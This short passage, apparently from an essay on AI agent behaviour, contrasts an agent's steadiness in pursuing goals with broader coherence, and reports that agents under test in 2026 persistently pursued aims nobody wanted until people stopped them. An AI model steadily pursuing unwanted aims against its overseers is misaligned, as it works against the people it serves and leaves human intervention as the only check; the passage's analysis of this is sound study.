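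Training probably affects steadiness much more than it affects this wider kind of coherence, because a developer can easily see that a job is unfinished but would have to compare the two databases to notice the conflict.

A system can also steadily pursue something that nobody wants. In 2026, agents under test persistently pursued unwanted aims and were stopped by people rather than by the consequences of those aims.
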